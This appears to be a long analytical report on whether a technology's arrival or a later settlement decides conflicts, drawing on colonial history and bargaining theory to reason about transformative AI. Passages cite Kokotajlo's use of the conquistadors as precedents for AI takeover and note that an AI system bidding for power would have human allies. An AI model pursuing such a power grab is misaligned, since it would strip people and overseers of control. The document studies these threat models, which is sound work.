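# Technologies Whose Arrival Decided the Outcome Before Any Settlement

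## What it means for a technology's arrival to decide an outcome

Some technologies gave their first owners so large an advantage that the other side lost before it could bargain. With others, the gap closed, and the agreement the two sides later reached did more to shape what followed. Firearms did both. In 1835 Māori with muskets landed in the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had no such weapons. In New Zealand, Māori had been buying muskets from European traders for a generation when, in 1840, about 500 of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, in which the British Crown promised them possession of their lands. The chiefs had more to bargain with than the Moriori did, although guns were not the only difference between the two peoples and Britain kept its promise badly.

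People now ask the same question about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects statements from company heads and US government bodies who want their side to have AGI first, including a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. That urgency makes sense if the first to have AGI can dictate terms to everyone else, but much less if rivals catch up and the parties then have to reach an agreement.

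### Arrival, settlement and losing

In this report, arrival means the period in which one side can use a new technology in a contest and the other side cannot yet match it. The Moriori lost before this period ended. For Māori facing Britain, it had largely ended by 1840 for muskets, but not for warships and artillery. Its length depends on the lead, which is how far ahead the first holder is in time or capability, and on diffusion, the spread of the technology to others by trade, copying, theft or independent invention.

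A settlement is a set of terms on rule, land, rights or the use of the technology, accepted by parties who could have harmed each other's interests by refusing. This definition excludes terms that a conqueror dictates to people who cannot resist, even when both sides sign.

We need to specify the outcome before we ask what decided it, because the answer can differ from one outcome to another. In New Zealand, for example, muskets may have mattered more to who owned the land than to who ruled the country. A loser is a party that ends up, against its will, with less control over its government, its land or its members' lives than it had before.

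A technology is arrival-decisive if who had it first largely determined who won and lost, so that later terms could change little for the losers. It is settlement-decisive if having it first left the main outcome open and later terms did most to determine it. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. Even predictions that AI will produce overwhelming weapons allow for different degrees of advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upset deterrence entirely, "leaving the fate of rivals subject to its will". Under subnuclear dominance, the winner would still have a very strong reason to negotiate with a nuclear-armed rival, but may have none to negotiate with a rival that lacks nuclear weapons. The same lead can therefore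 be decisive against one country and not against its neighbour.

### Two questions for any case

Does knowing who had the technology first predict the result? And could different later terms have changed it for the losers?

Classifying a case requires asking both whether the technology's arrival decided who won and whether a settlement decided what the losers kept. Suppose the side that first had a new weapon won eighteen of twenty contests, and that six of the eighteen losers kept most of their land by treaty while the other twelve lost everything. An observer who knew only which side had the weapon could have predicted nearly all the winners, but not what the losers would keep. The weapon's arrival seems to have decided who won, but the treaties need a closer look to explain who kept their land. If the answer to both questions is no, something else decided the outcome, perhaps disease or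 a dispute over a throne.

Hindsight can make a technology seem more decisive than it was. Famous conquests are a poor sample because people seldom cite cases where the first side to get a new weapon tried to conquer and failed. The side that gets a weapon first is also often richer or better organised, and might have won without it.

The second question is harder because nobody can rerun a negotiation, and it is easy to answer too generously. A conqueror could always have chosen to be kind, and if that counted, every conquest in history would be settlement-decisive. So "could" has to cover only terms that the losers, or allies acting for them, could have made the winner accept because refusing would have left the winner worse off.

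### Treaties among the winners

Many treaties from the history of European expansion are no evidence that a settlement decided anything for the people who lost, because those people were not parties to them. On 7 June 1494, the crowns of Castile and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas on a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Newly found lands west of the line would go to Castile, and those east of it to Portugal. Hardly anyone living on those lands had yet seen a European. The treaty affected which crown would colonise them, which is part of the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese and most of their neighbours speak Spanish, but it gave no one in the Americas a way to keep both crowns out.

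The Berlin Conference, from November 1884 to February 1885, brought together fourteen states, including the Ottoman Empire and the United States, but no African ruler had a seat. Its General Act opened the Congo basin to trade and required any power that claimed a new stretch of African coast to notify the others and establish some authority there. The conference drew fewer borders than its reputation suggests, because European governments did most of the dividing through bilateral deals before and after it.

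The treaties between Portugal and Castile were full settlements for the two signatories, since each could have made trouble for the other at sea. For the inhabitants of the lands the two powers were about to take, the treaties were part of the technology's arrival, because its first holders used them to avoid fighting each other over those lands. Anyone who claims that a settlement decided an outcome therefore has to specify for whom.

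### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", and they question whether winning a race to AGI would confer it. Without such an advantage, they point out, the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and those nations may eventually catch up.

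The definition is demanding, and whether a technology meets it depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a dominant power may have to be safe from attack both now and in the future.

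In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, including how large an advantage a team would need to outcompete the rest of the world. One estimate was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another member thought a team would need less, because a military advantage over the rest of the world might be enough without an economic one. Christiano thought a likelier path was a sudden change in which resources matter, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources would have 90% once everyone revalued them. He did not think this very likely, and he thought it depended on surprise.

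The group also argued over whether the Spanish conquests in the Americas were an example. One member held that a few hundred men had twice beaten empires of millions. Others answered that disease and hostage-taking explained much of the Spaniards' success, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI, added that an AI system bidding for power would have human allies too. The dispute depends partly on the words "and other advantages" in Bostrom's definition, which allow luck and diplomacy to count towards a decisive advantage. Luck and diplomacy have to be excluded when answering the first of the two questions, which asks about the technology.

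Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage marks only one end of the scale for sorting cases. A technology that gave its holder such an advantage would decide the outcome for everyone when it arrived, but much smaller leads have been enough against particular peoples. The Māori who landed in the Chathams were nowhere near world domination, and the Moriori still lost everything to them.

### Lock-in

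Who wins is a separate question from how long the result lasts. William MacAskill, a philosopher who now works on AI at the research group Forethought, discusses how long results last in the group's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

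MacAskill argues that more obvious definitions of lock-in fail. Defining it as a state that no one can leave would miss cases where rulers could change course but never will, and defining it as a state that persists would miss a society that keeps changing after the moment that settled where it would end up. For example, if either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI, its government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country it was could still matter throughout. He accepts that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary dependence on the past, since "notable" and "significantly" have no exact meaning here. "Decisive" is similarly imprecise, because both it and "lock-in" describe how much uncertainty an event removes.

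Arrival and lock-in can come apart. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, three centuries after the fall of the Aztec capital, so its victory had not locked in Spanish rule. But the Aztec state never came back. Settlements can lock things in as well. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form and might last far longer if the United States reached superintelligence first and built them into institutions that AI systems enforce. (Enslaved people and Native nations had no seat at that convention either.)

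### When influence over the future is greatest

Longtermists hold that an action matters most for its effect on the very long-run future. For them, the difference between the two kinds of technology affects when to spend money and effort. If the arrival of AI decides the outcome, influence is greatest before AI arrives, and whatever the losers saved for later will be of little use to them. If a settlement decides the outcome, the later period of bargaining may matter more, and it helps to enter it with resources.

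Bostrom's book leans towards the view that the arrival of superintelligence would decide the outcome. In his account, "the first superintelligence might well get a decisive strategic advantage", and its goals would then determine how all the accessible resources of the universe are used. Many longtermists came to hold similar views. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had the impression that many people he knew thought there was a more than 30% chance that the present is the most influential time ever.

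In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) doubted that we are. He defined the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no means of knowing it lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. By this measure, there is a strong case for investing now and spending later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, and if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold.

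Only an exceptionally influential present could outweigh that, and MacAskill gave two reasons to doubt that the present is so influential. The first is about base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a person picked at random is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising even that second probability to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides a factor of about three. The second reason is that the claim strikes him as fishy. When people reason their way to the conclusion that they live at the most important moment of all time, he thinks it more likely that they have made an error. His example is Li Si, an adviser to the state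 of Qin in ancient China, who urged his king to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The second argument is inductive. A well-educated European of 1600 believed that witches summoned storms and knew of almost none of the dangers to humanity's survival. They would have done better to pass their money on to the present. Knowledge is still growing, so people today should expect their successors to spend money better than they can.

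MacAskill gave some weight to the other side, above all to the speed of technological change, because a world that runs quickly through possible inventions is more likely to hit on a critical one. But he thought this singled out the next few thousand years, not the present generation. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed different starting odds, which MacAskill rejected as too sensitive to which people one counts. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influentialness. The base-rate argument concerns a claim about all of history, so it has little force against the claim that one generation of one people faced its decisive moment, as the Moriori plainly did in 1835.

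In a later interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that his view had shifted. Since writing the article, he had informally compared forecasts based on long-run averages with forecasts based on reasoning about the mechanism at work, and the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI progress. The evidence about AI had also changed, as models were now doing well on tests of machine-learning research. And investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that most expert forecasters did not share his view, and that he wished he had kept score formally.

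A good forecasting record partly answers the old argument by weakening the suspicion that the reasoning must have gone wrong, but a handful of successful predictions doesn't provide evidence anywhere near a factor of ten million. Still, to decide what to work on now, people only need better opportunities than those who could inherit the money are likely to have, not the best in all of history.

His newer estimate is also more moderate than the word "hinge" suggests. Forethought's essay puts the expected fall in the variance of the future's value this century at about a third, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. That average could mean that every possible future narrows somewhat, or that there is a one-in-three chance that nearly everything is determined and otherwise little is. Only the second possibility resembles a technology whose arrival decides the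 outcome.

The essay also warns that the moment of greatest influence may come before anyone can make an outcome permanent. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then for forty. Negotiators who waited until permanent control was possible would then be too late. But acting early does not necessarily have more impact. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, distinguishes the probability that AGI comes soon from leverage, the expected impact of a given strategy if it does. Someone can be nearly sure that AGI is close and still do more good by preparing for a later arrival.

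## Bargaining theory and the terms a weaker side can get

Political scientists model war as failed bargaining, which lets them work out what a stronger side would lose by refusing a weaker side's terms. Much later work builds on the version in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon wanted to explain why wars happen even though they destroy things the two sides could have shared. The same model can be used to calculate the most that a weaker side can hope to get from a stronger one.

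### The range of deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, such as a territory, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The leader, which has the better weapons, wins with a probability of 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The leader can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the other side 40 − 10 = 30. These add up to only 80 because the war uses up 20. Any deal that gives the leader between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides.

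Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the whole prize counts as 1, the range runs from the leader's chance of winning minus the leader's costs to that chance plus the other side's costs. He measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so the same number of deaths is a smaller cost to a leader that values the land highly. The range does not determine where within it the two sides will settle. A leader that can make one final demand will get close to 70 percent of the prize, while a skilful opponent might hold it to 50 percent.

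The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide, but Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the range still exists. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and save the cost of fighting. They don't because whoever lost the draw might fight anyway.

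Suppose a new weapon raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.95. The leader can then expect 85 from war, so the other side can get at most 15. Five of that comes from the other side's small chance of victory, and 10 comes from the leader's wish to avoid the cost of war. If the leader were certain to win, the other side could get at most what the war would cost the leader.

| Situation | Leader's chance of winning | Cost of war to the leader | What the leader expects from war | Most the other side can get |
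|--|--|--|--|--|
| Small lead | 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Large lead | 0.95 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Large lead, but the other side can do serious harm | 0.95 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Large lead, but the land is worth only 60 to the leader without the other side's cooperation | 0.95 | 10 | 47 | 53 |

In the last two rows, the weaker side would still lose nineteen wars out of twenty, but it can hold out for about half the prize.

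### Doing harm and withholding cooperation

Branislav Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, separates a side's ability to bear harm from its ability to inflict it, and argues that earlier models had neglected the second. In his model, offers and fighting alternate over many rounds, but as in Fearon's simpler model, the more harm a side can do, the better the best terms it can get. One of his examples is France, which gave up in 1940 after about 90,000 deaths, although it had taken some 400,000 casualties defending Verdun in 1916. In his account, the German attack had wrecked the French command's ability to organise a defence, so further fighting could no longer hurt Germany enough to improve the terms. France could still have kept fighting from Algiers, and Germany promised to leave the French fleet alone in return for its not doing so.

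Slantchev reads Japan's surrender in August 1945 similarly. Japan still had more than two million men under arms, and its army leaders hoped to make an invasion so bloody that the United States would soften its terms. The rapid collapse of their forces in Manchuria under Soviet attack destroyed that hope. Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed. Slantchev offers his cases as illustrations, not tests.

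The ability to do harm helps the weaker side only if the leader expects it to be used. In the third row of the table, the weaker side expects 5 − 10 = −5 from war, so it would rather surrender everything than fight. A leader that knows this can demand the whole prize. Fearon suggests that small nations, such as the Finns and the Chechens, sometimes fight losing wars to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Todd Sechser, in *Goliath’s Curse* (2010), uses the same motive to explain why weak states so often defy much stronger ones. The stronger side could compensate the weaker side for the reputation it would lose by giving in, through smaller demands or side payments, but Sechser argues that military strength adds to the information problems that prevent this.

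The economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, explains why cooperation matters as much as harm. A strong enough army can seize land, expel people or kill them without anyone's cooperation. But "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", so a conqueror that wants people to work, trade or show it where the silver is must give them a reason. That reason may be a threat, as in forced labour, so the losers may be treated badly even when the conqueror needs them. Being needed gets them terms only to the extent that they can withhold something even under threat, by running away, working badly or selling to someone else.

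The treaties that the United States made with Native nations allow a rough check on whether terms follow power. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, Arthur Spirling (2014) used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh. He found that the terms changed little in 1871, when the president lost the right to negotiate such treaties, although historians often treat that year as the turning point. They had become harsher half a century earlier, as the United States grew stronger relative to the nations it was dealing with. The timing fits the model but doesn't show which part of the model explains the change, because after the War of 1812 Native nations both faced many more settlers and lost most of the help they had been getting from Britain. A scale based on wording also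 doesn't account for the promises that the United States later broke.

### Promises that the stronger side has no reason to keep

A good deal is worth little if the other side can break it after growing stronger. This is a commitment problem, because a side that will be stronger later cannot convince others that it will keep today's promises. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers with no sheriff to protect them. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but neither can trust a truce because each would shoot the other in the back given the chance.

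A second period shows how this can cause a war. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for two years, and a war this year decides who gets it in both. The rising side has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but a new weapon will raise that to 90% next year. Each side loses 10 by fighting. If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, the most the rising side can offer it this year is the full 100. Next year the rising side could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves at most 20 for the declining side. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the declining side, so it prefers war now.

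A deal that gave the declining side 100 this year and 60 next year would leave each side 10 better off than fighting. The rising side would sign it, but both sides know that next year it would have no reason to hand over the 60. So they may fight even if they agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants. As Fearon puts it, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects an attack.

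According to Powell, war follows when the shift in power (what a side could secure by force) from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side could secure 30 by fighting this year and 80 by fighting next year, a shift of 50, while peace saves only 20. If the new weapon raised its chance of winning only to one half, it could secure 40 next year, a shift of 10, and the two sides could keep the peace.

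A permanent shift makes this worse, because the declining side suffers the losses of a war only once but gets less every year that it is weaker. In the two-year example, the two sides can keep the peace if each would lose 40 by fighting instead of 10, since the declining side would get 120 from war now and up to 150 from peace. But if the prize lasts ten years, with the same losses from fighting, it would get 760 from war now and at most 230 from peace.

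In Fearon's model, which runs indefinitely, the declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is how much it values next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.95 and the war costs the declining side as much as the whole prize is worth over two years, it attacks when the rising side's chances are set to grow from 50% to 54%.

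That result looks too strong, since small shifts in power happen all the time and seldom lead to war. Powell traced part of the problem to Fearon's treatment of war's damage as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible over an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction of the prize for good, the loss remains significant however far ahead the two sides look. For very patient sides, a war that destroys a fifth of the prize is then worth fighting only if the chances of winning would otherwise shift by more than 25 percentage points, and a war that destroys half of it is never worth fighting.

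A new technology may leave either side in decline. A side that sees its enemy about to get better weapons has a reason to strike before the weapons arrive. The first side to have the technology has the same reason once it expects others to catch up. This is why some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s, before it had an atomic bomb, and why similar fears arise about a race to build AI.

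Weapons that favour whoever attacks first create a similar problem without any long-term change. If war costs each side 10% of the prize's value, and striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, at least one side will want to attack however the prize is divided. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often that large, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to resolve.

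When territory is itself a source of strength, the weaker side must decide whether to concede any of it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. But in a later model of Fearon's that Powell describes, small concessions need not lead to war. The stronger side keeps demanding a little more, but never enough to make fighting worthwhile for the weaker side, which can lose ground this way for years. War breaks out only when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would abruptly change the balance of power.

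States have ways to avoid war. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an interest in giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. A state with a new technology could do this by sharing it. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds that a declining power may keep up trade barriers instead of fighting, which is wasteful but leaves less to fight over. Both courses are risky for the side that takes them, and deterring a rival indefinitely is also expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

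The commitment problem also limits what strong states can get by threats. Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, estimates that strong states' coercion succeeds only about a third of the time, and argues that their targets often expect punishment even if they obey. This rate probably understates strong states' influence, since the easiest targets give way before anyone makes a threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested part of this by describing an imaginary dispute with China to a representative sample of Americans. Respondents found China's threats more believable, and its promises of restraint less believable, when it was described as more powerful. A record of past restraint made the promises more believable. Survey respondents are not facing conquest, but the result suggests that a powerful state can gain something by keeping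 its word when nobody forces it to.

### What to expect from the historical cases

If the model is roughly right, a technology's arrival should decide the outcome when its first holder can stay ahead for longer than the other side would need to copy it. Until the other side has copies, it has poor odds and few means of doing harm, so even the best terms it can get are bad. The time between the first weapon and the first copy may be a poor guide to the length of the lead, because a leader that keeps improving its weapons can make every copy out of date. A short lead isn't always safer for the weaker side, since it gives the leader a reason to attack while it still can. The outcome depends on whether the leader can finish a war before its lead ends.

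A technology's arrival should also decide more of the outcome when the winner needs nothing from the losers that it can't take by force. Settlers who want farmland gain little from the people living on it, but traders who want furs or spices depend on people who know how to supply them. The same weapons should therefore have led to different terms in different places.

Finally, a technology's arrival should determine more of the outcome when no third party can make the winner keep its promises. That party could be a court, or a rival power willing to arm the losers or fight alongside them, for as long as it stayed interested. Without such a party, winners should have gone back on even generous treaties as the balance of power shifted, so the terms in force fifty years later are a better measure of what a settlement achieved than the terms originally signed. This prediction would be wrong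 if peoples with a powerful ally kept no more of their land than isolated peoples did.

### Misjudgement, divided sides and extermination

Bargaining theory predicts tendencies. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also found that the commitment argument does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is wiped out, though most wars end with both sides surviving.

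People also misjudge their chances. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides bargain over $100 and war costs each $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. Simply telling the other side the truth may not help. Before the two countries went to war in 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army, and Japan could not correct the mistake without revealing how it planned to win. New weapons make such errors more likely, since hardly anyone has seen them used. A people may then refuse the best terms it will ever get, or give in to a force it could have beaten.

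The model treats each side as a single person, but few societies act like one. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that in the 1780s the United States promised land to Native nations and sent troops to evict settlers who took it, but more kept coming. By 1786 several Native nations had formed an alliance in response. A government that means to keep its promises but cannot control its own people is no more useful to the other side than one that plans to break them. Powell shows that internal division can also cause wars that a united state would avoid, because a faction may prefer winning a destructive war and staying in power to accepting a peace that would remove it.

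Bargaining also requires a winner who would accept less than the losers' destruction. Schelling distinguishes between raiding Comanche villages to make the Comanches behave and hunting them down to exterminate them. The victims might suffer much the same either way, but only in the first case could they save themselves by complying. When the winner wants the other people gone, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war, and offering labour or trade will not help. The victims' ability to do harm still matters, because the attacker may decide that extermination is not worth the losses.

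## Case histories of the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are often the examples behind the view that a better-armed newcomer can win before anyone has time to bargain. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses them to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a large region. Many historians now dispute the account of a few Spaniards beating whole empires, partly because most soldiers on the winning side in Mexico were indigenous. Disease and civil war complicate that account further.

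### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and a licence to explore and take captives, but not to conquer. Sources differ slightly on the size of his force. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) gives him fifteen horses on the march inland, while Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World* lists 600 men and sixteen horses.

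Hernán Cortés's target was the Aztec empire, in which the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, collected tribute from other city-states. On the way he fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, a state the Mexica had surrounded but never conquered. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma.

Cortés wrote that he took Moctezuma prisoner a week after reaching Tenochtitlan and ruled the empire through him for months. Townsend, drawing on work by Francis Brooks, doubts this. Cortés told nobody outside Mexico at the time, although he had men who could build ships to carry the news, and his companions' accounts often describe Moctezuma continuing to rule. Cortés also had a legal motive for the story. The Spanish king, Charles V, could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so it helped Cortés to claim that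 Moctezuma had submitted before his people "rebelled". Townsend thinks the arrest came in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés.

Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. The Spaniards he had left in the city massacred people at a religious festival, and the Mexica rose against them. Moctezuma died in Spanish custody. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along the causeways, losing between 400 and 600 men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

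The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early the next year. When Cortés counted his troops on 28 April 1521, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 other foot soldiers and 18 artillery pieces. Estimates of the indigenous army that fought beside them, which Kokotajlo took from Wikipedia, range from 80,000 to 200,000, so at most about one soldier in ninety was Spanish. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521, after a siege of nearly three months.

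### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, about a third of them on horseback. The empire was larger than the Aztec one and had just been through a civil war. After the emperor Huayna Capac died, his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar had fought over the succession, and Atahualpa had won.

On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the town square of Cajamarca. He left his army outside and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men rushed out of the surrounding buildings, killed a great many of the attendants and seized Atahualpa. For months the Spaniards gave orders through him while his subjects collected a ransom of gold and silver. They killed him in July 1533 despite the ransom. That November they entered Cuzco, the capital, with help from Huáscar's side, which saw Atahualpa's generals as occupiers. The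 Spaniards put Manco Inca, a young prince from Huáscar's side, on the throne.

Manco rebelled in 1536. After failing to retake Cuzco, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains to the north-west, where he and his sons ruled a small independent state. The Spaniards captured the last of those sons, Túpac Amaru, in 1572 and beheaded him in Cuzco, forty years after Cajamarca.

### Ships, steel and horses

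Townsend makes the strongest case that technology decided the war in Mexico. She rejects the old story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods, which rests on accounts written decades later. She argues that the Mexica recognized the Spaniards' better equipment early on and responded sensibly to it.

On open ground, a couple of hundred Spaniards could hold off a very large force. Their crossbow bolts and bullets pierced cotton armour from a distance, while Spanish steel armour stopped most arrows, so Mexica archers gained little from being able to shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner. Three horsemen could turn a losing fight into a rout of the enemy. By Cortés's count, he lost no Spaniards in battle during the first several weeks of the final campaign.

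Guns seem to have mattered less than their fame suggests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo ranked the technologies after reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of both conquests, putting horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small sailing ships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for taking the city, since they let Cortés sink the canoes defending it. Even steel armour was less of an advantage than it sounds, because many of Cortés's men swapped theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, as Kokotajlo pointed out in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

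Steel and cavalry were ancient in Europe and Asia, but ships that could bring them across the Atlantic, and then bring more, were new in 1519. Townsend considers these ships more important than any weapon Cortés had with him. Cortés built forts along the road to the coast before he attacked Tenochtitlan. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards, and many of the indigenous allies left. According to the usual account, the allies came back when a Mexica prophecy of victory within eight days failed, but in Cortés's letter they came back just after another ship had landed powder and crossbows.

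Ships also let the Spaniards try again after a defeat. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lost about half his men to Maya fighters on the coast of Yucatán. The Spaniards in Cuba sent another expedition the next year. The Mexica could not have attacked Seville even if they had defeated Cortés. This is why Townsend calls the conquest inevitable, if not by Cortés then by someone soon after him. That seems too strong, given that the Mapuche of southern Chile faced much the same equipment and kept most of their land for another three centuries.

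The Mexica also learned quickly. They made longer spears to use against horses, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish ships into shallow water. But when they captured a cannon, they had neither powder nor trained gunners, so they sank it in the lake. Drawing on R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest, Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that Inca forces in Peru captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Copying had begun within a few years in both places, but Tenochtitlan fell only 28 months after Cortés landed.

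Weapons alone can't explain the fall of Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards already had steel, horses and guns when the Mexica drove them out in June 1520. By the following summer, the Spaniards had more ships on the lake and a far larger indigenous army, and the Mexica had been through an epidemic.

### Indigenous allies and civil war

Recent historians give the Spaniards' native allies a central role in the conquests. Dyck reviews eight books on the subject, including Stefan Rinke's history of the fall of Tenochtitlan, which treats that event as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican states. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did much to change the field, now has doubts even about the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

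The allies had their own reasons for joining the Spanish, but they were also afraid of them. Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for generations, and other cities resented paying the Mexica tribute. Cortés boasted that before Tlaxcala made peace, he had burned more than ten of its villages, one with over 3,000 houses. Moctezuma offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal, but in Townsend's view this reward was distant compared with the immediate threat of horsemen in their streets.

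In Peru, the recent civil war also brought the Spaniards allies. Huáscar's supporters helped them against Atahualpa's generals, as did peoples whom the Incas had conquered within living memory. Thousands of Cañari warriors from what is now southern Ecuador marched north with the conquistador Sebastián de Belalcázar.

Alliances explain how 900 Spaniards came to have an army, but not why they ended up ruling it. Kokotajlo raises this puzzle because the conquerors were as divided as their enemies. Cortés had to fight a Spanish army mid-campaign, and Pizarro fought a civil war against his former partner. An ambitious local ruler might have played one Spanish faction off against another and won.

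One reason the Spaniards' allies in Mexico did not turn on them may be that each ally wanted to defeat a particular neighbour and none could speak for the rest. Only the Spaniards could call for more ships, so a city that turned on them in 1522 would have faced the next fleet, and probably its old enemies as well.

### When the epidemics came

Smallpox reached Mexico with Narváez's fleet in the spring of 1520. It moved slowly inland, and McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, dates its arrival in Tenochtitlan to September or October. By then Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the city, seized its ruler and lost almost everything he had gained, so disease cannot explain any of these events.

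The smallpox epidemic may explain much of what followed. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died of the disease after eighty days in power. A new Mexica ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by campaigning against them, but his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, never had the chance, and Cortés took control of those towns one at a time. The epidemic also killed rulers on Cortés's own side, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued most strongly for standing by the Spaniards after their defeat. These deaths also helped Cortés, because towns that had lost their chiefs asked him to appoint new ones.

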